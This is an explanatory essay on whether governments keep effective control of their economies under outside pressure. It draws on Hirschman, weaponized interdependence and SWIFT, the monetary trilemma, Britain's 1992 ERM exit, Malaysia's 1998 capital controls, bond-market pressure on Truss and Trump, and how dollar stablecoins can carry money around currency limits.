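# Whether governments keep control of their economies when outsiders can redirect capital, supply chains and migration

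## What economic control means, and how outsiders come to hold it

Governments have legal authority over most of what happens in their economies. They set taxes, license banks, and decide which goods may cross the border and who may settle inside it. But their decisions may not have the effects they want, because money, goods, people and computing capacity can move, and firms, investors or governments abroad often influence where they go. Scholars have studied this gap between legal authority and actual results since at least the 1940s, under headings such as sovereignty, interdependence and, more recently, geoeconomics (the use of economic ties for political ends).

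France in the early 1980s is a clear example. François Mitterrand's Socialist government took office in 1981 with a parliamentary majority and carried out most of its programme to reduce unemployment through higher public spending, higher wages and the nationalisation of banks and large industrial groups. But French households spent some of the extra money on imports, investors sold francs, and France belonged to the European Monetary System, whose members had agreed to keep their exchange rates within narrow bands. The government devalued the franc three times in under two years and limited how much currency citizens could take abroad. In March 1983 it turned to spending cuts and tax rises, although no foreign government had overruled a French law.

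Formal control is the legal authority to decide an economic matter, and France kept it throughout. Effective control is the ability to achieve the chosen result for as long as the government needs, at a cost it will accept. Both conditions matter because a government can carry out almost any policy for a week, or at ruinous expense. A country with a three-month stockpile of a metal, for example, controls its supply of that metal for three months. Effective control also comes in degrees and applies to particular goals, so a government can lose it over the exchange rate and keep it over pensions.

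Loss of effective control is easiest to see when a government abandons a policy, as France did, because the reversal has a date and usually a public explanation. Sometimes the government keeps the policy but pays for it through higher interest rates, spent reserves, subsidies or more expensive suppliers. The loss is then the extra amount it pays because of outside pressure. Loss of control is hardest to see when a government never tries the policy. If a finance ministry doesn't propose a tax because it expects investors to leave, the public record contains no trace of that decision. Memoirs, internal papers and comparisons with less exposed governments sometimes provide evidence, but a count of defeated policies will always understate outsiders' influence.

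Outsiders don't cause every failure of economic policy. French inflation ran well above West German inflation in 1981, so the franc would have come under strain even if no investor had disliked the new government. For each case, it helps to ask who could redirect capital, trade or migration, and whether the policy would have worked if they hadn't. It also matters whether the outsider is a state with a demand or many investors with none, because a government can bargain with a state.

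### Interdependence as a source of power

Trade benefits both sides, so a threat to stop it has force. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that the power a country gets from being able to interrupt trade depends on how hard its partner would find that trade to replace. Suppose two countries exchange 10 billion dollars of goods a year, which is half of the smaller country's trade and 2 percent of the larger one's. If the exchange stops, both lose the same amount of business, but the smaller country must find new buyers and suppliers for half of everything it trades, while the larger one barely has to adjust.

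Hirschman called this the influence effect, and the economic historian Barry Eichengreen has described how a dominant state could arrange its trade to create it on purpose. In the 1930s, Germany bought farm produce from south-eastern Europe at prices that other buyers would not match, and exporters there came to depend on a customer they could not replace. Eichengreen adds that Hirschman's book received one brief summary in a political science journal and then almost no citations. Interest in it has revived only recently. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes a working paper in which the economists Ernest Liu and David Yang measured how much pressure a country can apply by threatening to disrupt trade, and used the measure to test Hirschman's predictions. They found that China had outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States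 had less than the size of its economy would suggest. The measure captures the strength of a threat, but whether the threatened government gives way depends on how much harm it is prepared to accept.

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the American political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity, which is how much a country is hurt before it changes its policies, from vulnerability, which is how much it is still hurt after it has adjusted. Two countries that import the same share of their oil are equally sensitive to an embargo that raises prices equally in both. But if one can open domestic wells at moderate cost and the other has no oil in the ground, the second is more vulnerable. Keohane and Nye held that vulnerability was the better guide to power, because a country that can adjust has to endure the initial harm only until it does.

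A government, though, may not have time to wait for its economy to adjust. A central bank under speculative attack may have days to respond, and a carmaker short of one component may have weeks, while a new mine takes years to open. A country that looks safe in the long run can therefore lose effective control in the short run if its government must decide before the adjustment is complete.

In *The End of the Long American Century*, an essay on the American tariffs of April 2025, Keohane and Nye restated their point that the less dependent side of a relationship has the advantage. Other countries rely on American buyers and military protection, which gave President Trump leverage over them. The United States also depends on those countries, though less. The tariffs threw markets into chaos, and Trump soon withdrew most of the additional ones.

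Both of these accounts deal with pairs of countries. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, moved the argument to networks. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or data centres, and the ties between them. A node's degree is the number of ties it has. Networks of finance and information tend to grow unevenly, because newcomers prefer to connect where many others already have. In the simplest model, the chance that the next newcomer links to node *i* is proportional to that node's degree *k*:

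p(i) = k(i) / (sum of k over all nodes)

A node with 20 ties is then ten times as likely to gain the next one as a node with 2, and the gap widens as the network grows. Farrell and Newman list other forces with the same effect. A messaging service becomes more useful to each user as more people join, central firms learn faster because they see more business, and anyone who wants to leave must persuade many others to leave at the same time. Together, these forces create hubs, even if no one plans them as instruments of power. A hub is a firm, system or place through which a large share of a network's flows must pass.

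A state with authority over a hub can use that authority in two ways. It can read what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. They call either use weaponized interdependence. From here on, "chokepoint" means a hub whose controller can cut others off and for which no adequate substitute is quickly available.

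A hub gives a state power only if the state has legal or physical jurisdiction over it and domestic institutions that let it give the orders. The same hub can therefore let one state both watch and exclude others, let another do only one of these, and give a third no power. Farrell and Newman compare two networks. In financial messaging, the United States and the European Union together had both jurisdiction and suitable laws, and they used the network to watch and to exclude. In internet services, most of the large companies were American, and American agencies could obtain data from them. But Washington had committed itself to keeping online commerce largely free of government control, and had few means of making companies cut a country off. European privacy law makes it harder for European governments to collect data from internet providers.

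Keohane and Nye had expected lopsided dependence to shrink, because they thought networks would have several hubs and the gaps would fill in over time. Farrell and Newman reply that the important networks have become more centralised, and their figures for finance support this. They also concede that networks may change in the longer term, so much of the disagreement is about how long a hub lasts. Before 1914, Britain had a near monopoly of international communications and planned to use it against enemy economies, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. Farrell and Newman exclude from their theory commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure. They rightly describe their two case histories as only a check on plausibility. Both histories centre on the United States, where it is hard to distinguish control of hubs from sheer market size.

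### How dollars move, and the tools that stop them

Banks created the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, or SWIFT, to avoid depending on a competitor. In the early 1970s they sent payment instructions abroad by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, built a replacement and hoped its rivals would adopt it. Instead, a group of European and American banks founded SWIFT as a cooperative in 1973 and put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between London and New York. SWIFT sent its first message in 1977, when it had roughly 500 member firms in 22 countries. According to Farrell and Newman, by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. Competition policy helped it grow. After SWIFT turned away the French post office,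 the European Commission found in 1997 that it held a monopolistic position and had to admit such applicants, and still more institutions came to depend on it.

SWIFT carries only payment instructions, and the money in a dollar payment moves through dollar clearing. Suppose a Turkish textile firm owes a million dollars to a Brazilian cotton supplier. Each company's bank keeps a dollar account at a different New York bank, called its correspondent. The Turkish bank uses SWIFT to instruct its correspondent to pay. The correspondent deducts a million dollars from the Turkish bank's account and sends the money to the Brazilian bank's correspondent through either the Clearing House Interbank Payments System, which large banks own, or Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs. The second correspondent credits the Brazilian bank, which credits the supplier. Although neither company is American and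 the cotton never enters the United States, the payment has passed through two banks that must obey American law.

A bank that loses SWIFT can in principle send its instructions some other way, though more slowly and with more errors, but a bank that no American correspondent will serve has lost the ordinary route for dollars. The two hubs also fall under different authorities. Dollar clearing is subject to the United States alone. SWIFT is subject first to Belgium and the European Union, but also to the United States through its members' American business. For years, a data centre in Virginia that held copies of SWIFT's records also brought it under American authority.

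That data centre made the panopticon effect possible. In 1992 SWIFT had refused to open its records to the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, arguing that it was a carrier, like a telephone company. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas that SWIFT could not easily resist, and secretly used the records to trace terrorist finance. The chokepoint effect came in 2012, when a US Senate committee adopted language that would have let the government penalise SWIFT for serving Iranian banks. The EU then prohibited such services, and SWIFT disconnected the banks. Farrell and Newman judge that the EU would probably not have acted without American pressure, and that Washington might have struggled against united European opposition.

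The disconnection of Iran's banks was a form of sanctions, which are restrictions on trade or finance imposed to punish a target or change its behaviour. Ordinary sanctions bind the people and companies of the state that issues them. Secondary sanctions, such as those the United States restored over Iran in 2018, penalise companies of third countries that deal with the target. They force those companies to choose between doing business with the target and doing business with the state that issued the sanctions. A European manufacturer may be allowed under its own law to sell to the target, but if it would lose its American customers and dollar accounts by doing so, it will usually give up the smaller market, even if its own government encourages the sale.

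Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods or technology abroad, or require a licence for it. A prominent case is China's controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. A licence requirement can do damage even if no licence is refused, because manufacturers who don't know when a permit will arrive must plan for the possibility that it won't. Some controls also cover products made abroad with the controlling state's components or technology. This extends the state's authority along the supply chain, much as clearing extends a state's authority over payments that pass through its banks.

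Governments facing outside economic pressure can use capital controls and foreign reserves. Capital controls are limits, taxes or delays on moving money across a border; the International Monetary Fund (IMF) calls them capital flow management measures. Foreign reserves are a central bank's holdings of other countries' currencies and bonds, which it can sell to buy its own currency when others are selling it. Reserves can run out, and the central bank keeps most of them as securities and deposits in other countries, where another government can freeze them.

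### The monetary trilemma

Some limits on economic control arise without a hostile state or a hub. Under the monetary trilemma, a country cannot have a fixed exchange rate, free capital movement and its own interest-rate policy all at once. This result comes from work by the economists Robert Mundell and Marcus Fleming in the early 1960s.

An investor has 100 pesos. Kept at home for a year at interest rate *i*, they become 100 × (1 + *i*). The investor could instead buy dollars at a price of *S* pesos each, earn the foreign rate *i\**, and change the money back at the price expected next year, *Sᵉ*, ending with 100 × (1 + *i\**) × *Sᵉ*/*S*. If one choice pays better and nothing prevents the move, money flows towards it until the returns match. For small numbers this gives the interest parity condition:

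home interest rate = foreign interest rate + expected depreciation of the home currency

If the dollar rate is 4 percent and investors expect the peso to lose 5 percent in a year, peso deposits must pay about 9 percent.

If the government fixes the exchange rate and investors believe it will stay fixed, expected depreciation is zero, so the home interest rate must equal the foreign rate and the central bank cannot set its own. If it sets a lower rate, to reduce unemployment for example, investors sell pesos for dollars. To keep the exchange rate fixed, the central bank must supply those dollars from its reserves. When the reserves run low, it must raise the interest rate, let the currency fall, or stop people from moving their money. Each option gives up one of the three goals. Hong Kong ties its currency to the US dollar, lets capital move freely and follows American interest rates. The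 United States lets capital move freely, sets its own interest rate and lets the dollar float. For many years, China managed its exchange rate closely, kept considerable freedom to set interest rates and restricted the movement of capital.

The condition becomes much harsher when investors doubt the fixed rate. Suppose they see a one-in-ten chance that the government will devalue by 20 percent within the next month. Their expected loss for that month is 2 percent, and to offset it the central bank must raise interest rates by 2 percentage points a month, or roughly 24 points at an annual rate. The central bank still has formal control, since it can legally set such a rate, but its effective control is weaker because few governments could keep rates that high for long. Borrowers would default and firms would close, and investors know this, which gives them more reason to expect the devaluation.

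Real markets follow the condition loosely. Investors ask for extra return on currencies they think risky, and over short periods exchange rates often move differently from what interest rates imply. Capital controls loosen the condition further. A 3 percent tax on money leaving the country lets the home interest rate be up to about 3 percentage points lower before investors gain by moving their money out, provided the authorities can collect the tax. The trilemma also leaves the government a choice among the three goals, so it falls short of transferring power to outsiders. In 1983 France could have left the European Monetary System and let the franc float, but the government valued membership more than its programme.

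### Have states lost control, or did they never have it?

Scholars disputed at length in the 1990s whether episodes like this added up to a historic change. Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, made the best-known case that they did. In *The Retreat of the State*, Strange (1996) defined authority by the ability to bring about outcomes and argued that more and more of this ability lay outside the state. Strange came close to describing a loss of effective control in *The Declining Authority of States*, writing that heads of government had been the last to notice that their "command over outcomes is not what it used to be."

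Strange gave three reasons for the state's loss of authority, which *The Erosion of the State* restates: security and war-making had become less important, governments could no longer control the value of their currencies, and citizens no longer believed their governments' promises of welfare. Part of the lost authority had passed to transnational companies, which *The Retreat of the State* treats as political institutions with their own political relations to civil society, rather than as secret powers behind governments. Another part had passed to markets, and so to nobody in particular. Strange did not think that states could simply take it back by turning against markets. In *The Westfailure system*, Strange described the two as dependent on each other from the start, because production and trade needed the security that states provide, and states needed the growth and credit that the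 market economy provides.

Strange argued that growing government intervention in the 1990s hid a loss of power. This was a reply to the objection that governments were taxing, spending and regulating more than ever. The reply is reasonable, since a government can issue more rules and achieve less with them, but it also means that only evidence about outcomes could refute the thesis, not counts of laws or budgets.

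Stephen Krasner, an American political scientist, argued in *Sovereignty* that states had never been as sovereign as accounts of their decline assume. Rulers wanted to stay in power, and whenever it suited them they broke the principle that outsiders should keep out of a state's internal affairs. In a 2001 article Krasner wrote that a few states, most notably the United States, had enjoyed autonomy, control and recognition for most of their existence, but most others had not. Even weak states valued sovereignty, because recognition gave them access to international organisations and sometimes to international finance. Krasner expected globalization to change the scope of state authority but not the basic organisation of political life.

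This is a good correction to nostalgia, but it does not fully answer Strange's argument. A state that was never free of interference may still have had more control over its currency in 1960, when most governments restricted capital movements, than in 1995, when most rich countries' governments had stopped doing so.

The sociologist Linda Weiss made the more direct challenge. In *The Myth of the Powerless State* (1998), she argued that a state's capacity to transform its own economy was a competitive advantage in world markets, and that some of the most successful economies relied on institutions in which the state was deeply involved. In *Globalization and State Power*, she also objected that many writers had built the retreat of the state into their definition of globalization, and so had assumed what they needed to show. Comparing social policy, industrial policy and financial liberalisation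 across countries, she found that domestic institutions and political choices strongly shaped how governments responded to cross-border flows. If a government opened its financial system by choice, it is partly responsible for the flows that followed.

The history of SWIFT doesn't fully support either side. Banks built it across borders for their own purposes, largely as Strange would expect, but the authority it created went to governments, mainly in Washington and Brussels. Iran's government lost the authority that they gained. A study that measures only whether "the state" has grown weaker will average these gains and losses and find little change. The disagreement between Strange and Weiss is easier to test. If Weiss is right, governments that face the same outflow of money at about the same time should end up with different results, depending on their institutions and the sacrifices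 they accept.

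## Britain in 1992 and Malaysia in 1998: two answers to a run on the currency

Britain joined the exchange rate mechanism (ERM) of the European Monetary System in October 1990, which required it to keep the pound above about 2.78 German marks. The government hoped that tying the pound to the mark would lower inflation. For eighteen months the plan worked, and the Bank of England cut interest rates in steps from 15 percent to 10. Before entry, a Treasury paper had warned that markets could test Britain's resolve and advised the government to coordinate first with the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. OMFIF's *Treasury documents reveal warnings on UK exchange rate mishaps* (2023) recounts that the government joined without any such agreement.

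German reunification then increased spending and inflation in Germany, so the Bundesbank kept interest rates high while Britain was in recession. In IPPR's *1992 and all that*, a former Treasury official recalled that the British economy needed a much lower interest rate than sterling's place in the ERM allowed. Both the Treasury and investors could see that Britain faced the trilemma.

In June 1992 Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which set out the path to a single European currency, and France was due to vote on 20 September. Investors began to sell the weaker currencies in case the exchange-rate system collapsed. The British government announced on 3 September that it would borrow 10 billion ecus (a unit made up of European currencies) to buy pounds. Ten days later Italy devalued the lira. On the evening of 15 September, news agencies reported Helmut Schlesinger, the Bundesbank's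 president, as saying that a wider realignment of currencies would have been more effective.

By 9 a.m. on 16 September the Bank of England had spent over £1 billion buying pounds. At 11 a.m. the government raised interest rates to 12 percent, but the pound stayed at its floor in the Exchange Rate Mechanism. At 2:15 p.m. the government announced a rise to 15 percent from the next day. Share prices rose, according to the Bank of England's *Operation of monetary policy* (1992), because traders expected a devaluation and then lower interest rates. At 7:30 p.m. the chancellor, Norman Lamont, announced that Britain was suspending its membership of the mechanism.

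In *Britain's Last Currency Crisis*, the economic historian Alain Naef used the Bank's archives to put its spending that day at $22 billion. The Bank received pounds in exchange, so most of that money was not lost, but the pounds soon fell in value. Central Banking's *Cost of UK's fight to stay in ERM* gives the Treasury's best estimate of the cost as £3.3 billion. The Treasury compared the later value of the reserves with what they would have been worth without the intervention.

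### How a seller profits, and what it costs to stop one

Suppose a fund had borrowed £100 million on 16 September and sold it at the floor for 278 million marks. By 30 September the pound had fallen to about 2.51 marks, so the fund could buy back £100 million for 251 million marks, repay the loan and keep 27 million marks, less interest. Even at 15 percent a year, two weeks' interest would have been about £0.6 million, or 1.4 million marks. Had the peg held, the fund would have lost the interest plus the cost of any small rise in the pound. George Soros's Quantum Fund, the most famous of the sellers, made about a billion dollars this way.

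Betting against the pound had been even cheaper before that day. Speculators who borrowed pounds and sold them for marks could earn German interest on the marks, which offset much of the interest they owed on the pounds. ERM membership had at one point lowered British short-term rates to within 0.2 percentage points of German ones, which made the policy bearable at home but also made it cheap to bet against.

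By the interest parity condition, the central bank must offer enough interest to offset the devaluation that sellers expect. If investors expect a 10 percent devaluation within a month, sterling deposits must pay about 10 percent a month, or 120 percent a year before compounding. If they expect it within a week, the annual rate is about 520 percent. A rate of 15 percent a year offsets an expected fall of only 1.25 percent over a month. The pound actually lost nearly 10 percent against the mark in two weeks. Sweden, which was defending its own peg, raised its marginal lending rate to 500 percent on 16 September and kept the peg until November.

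Britain could legally have done the same. But most British mortgages had variable rates, the Conservatives had made home ownership a central promise, and the economy was already in recession. The Bank wrote afterwards that investors would not have found a defensive rate rise credible because it clearly conflicted with what the domestic economy needed. Investors correctly judged how much harm the government would accept.

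Naef blames sterling's exit from the Exchange Rate Mechanism on Schlesinger's remarks and British hesitation. He measures pressure on a currency with an index that combines exchange-rate changes, interest rates and central-bank intervention. Britain's index was 2.5 on 15 September and almost 50 the next day, while Italy, Portugal and Spain had looked more exposed for weeks. A statistical forecast that leaves out the remarks shows far less pressure, and Naef suggests that sterling might have survived until French voters approved the treaty. This is good evidence about the timing of the exit but weaker evidence that the peg could have lasted, because the index measures what investors are already doing and can be low just before a sudden run. After the French vote, the pound would still have been overvalued and Britain would still have needed lower interest rates than Germany.

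France came under attack straight afterwards and kept its peg. Between 17 and 25 September the Banque de France spent 35 billion dollars, 50 percent more than Britain had, and raised a key interest rate by 2.5 percentage points. It bought all the reserves back within 23 trading days. This fits Weiss's view that institutions and political choices shape what a government can withstand, but France also had help that Britain lacked. The Bundesbank openly supported the franc, whereas it bought pounds only when ERM rules required it or on Britain's account. Because the Bundesbank issued the currency everyone wanted, it could sell that currency without limit, so Germany's choice of whom to help mattered as much as any speculator's choice.

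Britain lost control of its exchange rate but could set its own interest rates again. The Bank of England cut its rate to 10 percent the next morning and to 9 percent later that month. In Treasury papers reported by The Independent, one official thought the exit might "well be a blessing in disguise", although it had weakened the government's authority.

### Malaysia closes the way out

Malaysia's government wanted low interest rates and a stable currency, and restricted the movement of capital to get them. The Asian financial crisis had begun in Thailand in July 1997 and spread as foreign lenders withdrew. Malaysia owed foreigners relatively little short-term debt, but its companies and households had borrowed heavily at home, and its stock market was worth about three times the country's annual output. The finance minister, Anwar Ibrahim, at first followed the policies the IMF was prescribing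 to Malaysia's neighbours. He raised interest rates and, in December 1997, announced an 18 percent cut in government spending. Output fell sharply, and by mid-1998 the prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, wanted to lower interest rates and expand credit.

Traders in Singapore made it difficult for the Malaysian government to keep interest rates low. *Did the Malaysian Capital Controls Work?* (Kaplan and Rodrik, 2002) describes how banks and funds there borrowed ringgit, the Malaysian currency, to sell for dollars. To attract the ringgit they needed, they offered between 20 and 40 percent interest on deposits, while banks in Malaysia paid about 11 percent, so savers moved their money to Singapore. Lower rates at home gave savers more reason to do this, and credit the government wanted for Malaysian companies instead financed bets against the currency.

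On 1 September 1998 the government required all sales of ringgit assets to go through authorised institutions in Malaysia, which made the Singapore market illegal, and ordered anyone holding ringgit abroad to bring it back. Foreigners who sold Malaysian securities had to keep the proceeds in the country for twelve months. The government also fixed the ringgit at 3.80 to the dollar, about 10 percent above its recent level, and began cutting interest rates. It did not restrict payments for trade, and foreign companies could still take out profits and dividends from factories and other direct investments. Mahathir dismissed Anwar on 2 September.

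The ban could work because traders in Singapore ultimately settled in ringgit through accounts at banks in Malaysia, and the government had authority over those banks. The United States has similar power over dollar clearing. Such controls depend on money passing through banks, and stablecoins now let some of it move without them.

In February 1999 the government replaced the twelve-month hold with a levy that fell the longer an investor stayed. Investors with money already in Malaysia paid 30 percent if they withdrew it within seven months, 20 percent between seven and nine months, 10 percent between nine and twelve, and nothing after a year. Those who brought money in later could withdraw it untaxed, but they paid 30 percent on profits withdrawn within a year and 10 percent on profits withdrawn afterwards. The government needed some investors to come back, and under the levy they were no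 longer trapped and knew how much they would owe at each date.

The controls worked as intended in the currency market. IMF staff found few reports of evasion, no black market in dollars appeared, and interest rates fell while the peg held. But the controls hurt Malaysia's reputation and raised its borrowing costs. Morgan Stanley removed the country from its international share index and took a year to announce that it would reinstate it. In September 1998 the extra interest on Malaysian bonds rose by more than 2 percentage points, while it fell for most neighbours. By May 1999 the government could again borrow a billion dollars abroad, at 3.3 percentage points above the American rate.

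### Did the controls speed up the recovery?

Korea and Thailand, which had gone to the IMF and left their capital markets open, also began to recover in late 1998, so many economists concluded that Malaysia's controls had made little difference. Kaplan and Rodrik objected that this compared countries at different stages of the crisis. Thailand had asked for help in July 1997 and Korea in November, while pressure on Malaysia, by their measure, peaked only in August 1998. They argued that without controls Malaysia would have had to go to the IMF too, and that its first year of controls should therefore be compared with Korea's first year under an IMF programme.

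In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

y(i,t) = a(i) + b × T(i,t) + c × M(i) × T(i,t) + u(i,t)

Here *y* is an outcome such as wages in country *i* at time *t*, and *a* is the country's normal level. *T* equals 1 during the twelve months after a country asked for IMF help or, in Malaysia's case, imposed controls, and 0 otherwise. *M* equals 1 only for Malaysia, and *u* is everything left over. *b* measures how far countries departed from normal in their crisis year, and *c* measures how much better or worse Malaysia did than the others. The usual method instead sets *T* to 1 for every country from September 1998. The full version also accounts for American interest rates, inflation and output.

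| Malaysia compared with Korea | Each country's own crisis year | Both from September 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of industrial output | 5.2 points higher | 16.7 points lower |
| Growth of GDP | 5.7 points higher | 7.5 points lower |
| Manufacturing employment | 19.1% higher | 18.4% higher |
| Real wages | 10.8% higher | 6.7% higher |
| Interest rates | 3.9 points lower | 4.9 points higher |
| Inflation | 1.8 points lower | 2.4 points higher |

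The choice of dates reverses four of the six results. Jobs and wages held up better in Malaysia on either method, so that is the firmest finding. Malaysia's reserves did worse than Korea's on either method, though Korea had received large IMF loans and Malaysia had not. The estimates cover the whole Malaysian package, including lower interest rates and more government spending, although the controls made most of it possible.

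Dornbusch (2002), in *Malaysia's Crisis*, disputed the timing, arguing that the panic was already ending when the controls arrived and that the controls caused the last spike in interest rates. His daily figures show offshore ringgit interest rates falling to around 10 percent during August and jumping to 28 percent on 1 September, the day the controls arrived. The Federal Reserve then cut American rates by 0.75 percentage points between September and November, which eased conditions everywhere. Malaysia had also started from a stronger position, with short-term foreign debt at 41 percent of reserves in 1996, against 193 percent in Korea.

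Dornbusch's daily series of offshore rates for August contradicts the 20 to 40 percent that Kaplan and Rodrik report for the eve of the controls, and casts real doubt on it. Their case also rests on comparisons with Korea. Malaysia's reserves kept falling through the summer while Korea's recovered, and Malaysian output in the third quarter was 11.5 percent lower than a year before, a deeper fall than Korea suffered in any quarter. Malaysian industry reached its low point in January 1999, six months after Korea's. Malaysia was clearly at an earlier stage of the crisis than Korea, but it is uncertain whether it would have needed the IMF. Dornbusch concluded only that the evidence showed neither a clear benefit nor obvious harm from the controls.

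Liliana Rojas-Suarez, in a published comment on Kaplan and Rodrik, argued that Malaysia's 1994 restrictions on capital inflows had driven trading in the ringgit to Singapore. If she is right, the government helped create the market that it had to close four years later.

Controls also let officials decide who suffers. *Cronyism and Capital Controls* (Johnson and Mitton, 2003) examined the share prices of politically connected companies. Those tied to Mahathir gained an estimated 5 billion dollars in market value during September 1998, with about 32 percent of that, or 1.6 billion, coming from the increased value of their connections. Johnson and Mitton concluded that the controls provided a screen behind which the government could support favoured firms. Mahathir dismissed Anwar a day after the controls began, so share prices can't fully separate the effects of the two events. The two were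 also connected, since investors trusted Anwar and removing him without controls would probably have set off another run on the ringgit.

*Malaysian Capital Controls*, a later IMF paper by Tamirisa, Johnson and colleagues (2006), found that the measures brought neither major economic benefits nor major costs. This matters for the question of control because Malaysia's government had defied the markets and the IMF and got the interest rate and exchange rate it chose, without the serious economic damage that critics had predicted.

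### What the IMF now accepts

In September 1998 an IMF spokesman responded to Malaysia's controls by saying that restrictions on capital did not help to build investor confidence. The next month its forecasters warned of "an important setback" to the country's recovery, but a year later they described the recovery as strong. The IMF allowed Iceland to restrict outflows during the global financial crisis of 2008, and in 2012 it adopted a general policy, the Institutional View. The policy holds that capital flows bring large benefits, but full freedom of movement is not the right goal for every country at all times. Governments may restrict inflows during a surge, and outflows when they threaten to cause a crisis, provided the controls don't replace other necessary changes in policy.

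The IMF's *Review of The Institutional View on The Liberalization and Management of Capital* (2022) went further on inflows, allowing a country to limit them even before a surge if foreign debt is building up dangerously. The main danger is a currency mismatch, in which a company earns ringgit, for example, but owes dollars. If the ringgit falls by a third against the dollar, the debt grows by half in local money while the company's income stays the same. The IMF would accept a limit on banks' foreign borrowing, among other measures. It still accepts limits on outflows only during a crisis or when one is imminent.

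The shift matters because the IMF lends to governments in trouble and advises the rest. In 1998, a finance ministry that imposed capital controls had to argue against the IMF, even though it might soon need a loan from it. Today the ministry can cite the IMF's own rules to defend controls, if it meets the conditions.

### A floating currency gives only partial shelter

Britain's exit allowed it to let the pound float and set interest rates at home. Hélène Rey argued in *Dilemma not Trilemma*, a paper for the 2013 conference of central bankers at Jackson Hole, that these powers are not enough to keep control of an economy. She described a global financial cycle in which credit, capital flows and the prices of risky assets rise and fall together across countries. American monetary policy helps to drive this cycle. When interest rates in the United States are low and markets are calm, large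 international banks borrow more and lend more abroad. A country with a floating currency then receives large amounts of cheap credit whether or not its economy needs it. If its central bank raises interest rates to slow the boom, the higher return may attract still more money.

Rey tracked the cycle with the VIX, an index of how much investors expect American share prices to swing. Using data from 1990 to 2012, she found that all kinds of capital inflow except foreign direct investment rose when the VIX was low, and that credit growth tended to rise too. She concluded that a country can have an independent monetary policy "if and only if" it manages capital flows, either directly or through limits on bank lending and borrowing. She preferred limits on banks, and would use capital controls where those limits fell short.

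Global credit inflows were only weakly correlated with a calm VIX, at 0.24, and the correlation was no stronger for most regions. Gross flows, which count money going in and out separately, tended to move together, but net flows did not. A central bank with a floating currency still sets its short-term interest rate, as Britain did on the morning after it left the ERM. It has less control over how much its banks and companies borrow and at what price, and Malaysia got into trouble through that kind of private borrowing.

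### When the investors hold government bonds

Rich countries that borrow in their own floating currencies have no peg to defend, so they cannot run out of reserves defending one. Investors can still sell these governments' bonds, which pushes up the interest rate the governments must pay.

On 23 September 2022 the new British government of Liz Truss announced about £45 billion a year of tax cuts, funded by borrowing, without an independent forecast of their effect. The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, and in four trading days the yield on thirty-year government bonds rose from under 4 percent to about 5. British pension funds had borrowed against such bonds. As bond prices fell, lenders demanded more collateral, so the funds sold bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. On 28 September the Bank of England began buying bonds to stop the spiral, and it spent £19.3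 billion before ending the purchases on 14 October, as planned. Truss dismissed her chancellor the same day. His successor cancelled nearly all the tax cuts three days later, and Truss then announced her resignation.

Investors forced Truss's reversal more directly than they had forced Britain out of the ERM, because her government had just won the argument within its own party and intended to continue. But British sellers did the most damage. Bank of England researchers later attributed at least half of the fall in bond prices to forced sales by pension funds, a weakness that regulators could have corrected beforehand. Conservative members of parliament had also rebelled against abolishing the top rate of income tax, and Truss dropped that proposal on 3 October. With inflation near 10 percent, the Bank would not keep buying bonds to protect the budget. If the pension funds had not been forced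 to sell, the government might have kept part of its plan.

The American case is less clear. After President Trump announced steep tariffs on most countries on 2 April 2025, share prices fell heavily. Investors normally buy US Treasury bonds when shares fall, but within days they were selling these too, and the dollar weakened. The ten-year yield rose from about 4 percent on 4 April to about 4.5 percent on 9 April. That afternoon, hours after the higher tariffs had taken effect, Trump suspended most of them for 90 days. He told reporters that he had been watching the bond market and that people were getting queasy. His remark is direct evidence that the market influenced his decision, but his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the pause had been the strategy all along and had brought dozens of governments into negotiations.

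Trump's own account explains the timing more convincingly, although falling share prices and complaints from business also pushed him towards the pause. The investors did not get him to withdraw the policy. He kept a 10 percent tariff on nearly all imports, and on the day of the pause he raised the rate on Chinese goods to 125 percent. In August 2025 he imposed separate rates on dozens of countries after all, many of them lower than in April, and no comparable sale of Treasury bonds followed.

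## Dollar stablecoins and whether capital controls still hold

Malaysia could shut the Singapore market in ringgit because trades there settled through accounts at Malaysian banks. Today a saver can hold dollars without a dollar bank account by using stablecoins, privately issued digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value against a currency, nearly always the US dollar. Stablecoins give people a new way around limits on buying foreign currency, but the evidence on how much money people move this way is still poor.

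### From a local bank account to tokens abroad

A stablecoin issuer creates tokens when a customer pays in dollars. Circle, an American company, issues the stablecoin USDC. If a trading firm sends Circle a million dollars, Circle credits the firm with a million USDC on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly and anyone can read. Circle puts the dollars into reserves, mostly short-term US government debt and overnight loans secured by that debt. When the firm hands the tokens back, Circle destroys them and returns the dollars.

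Most holders cannot redeem tokens this way. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, redeems only for registered customers and only $100,000 or more at a time, according to *Understanding Stablecoins* (Adrian, Bains and colleagues, 2025). Everyone else has to sell to another user, and dealers keep the price close to a dollar. If USDT slips to 99 cents, a dealer can buy a million tokens for $990,000 and redeem them for a million dollars, less fees. Dealers will do this only while they trust the reserves. In March 2023, USDC fell below a dollar after the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, which held some of Circle's reserves.

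Suppose a saver lives in a country that limits purchases of foreign currency, and wants to move the equivalent of $5,000 abroad. She transfers local money from her bank to an exchange, a company that swaps ordinary money for tokens. The bank sees the payment and the exchange knows who she is, so the regulator can make both report, cap or refuse the transfer. At first the exchange keeps the tokens for her in a "hosted" wallet, and can still block a withdrawal. She then moves them to an "unhosted" wallet, which she controls with a secret key.

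From here on, anyone can see the tokens move between addresses, but the ledger shows no names, and no company in her country has to approve a transfer. She can leave the tokens where they are, or send them to an exchange abroad, sell them and put the dollars in a foreign bank. That exchange may know who she is, but her own government will find out only if the authorities in the exchange's country cooperate.

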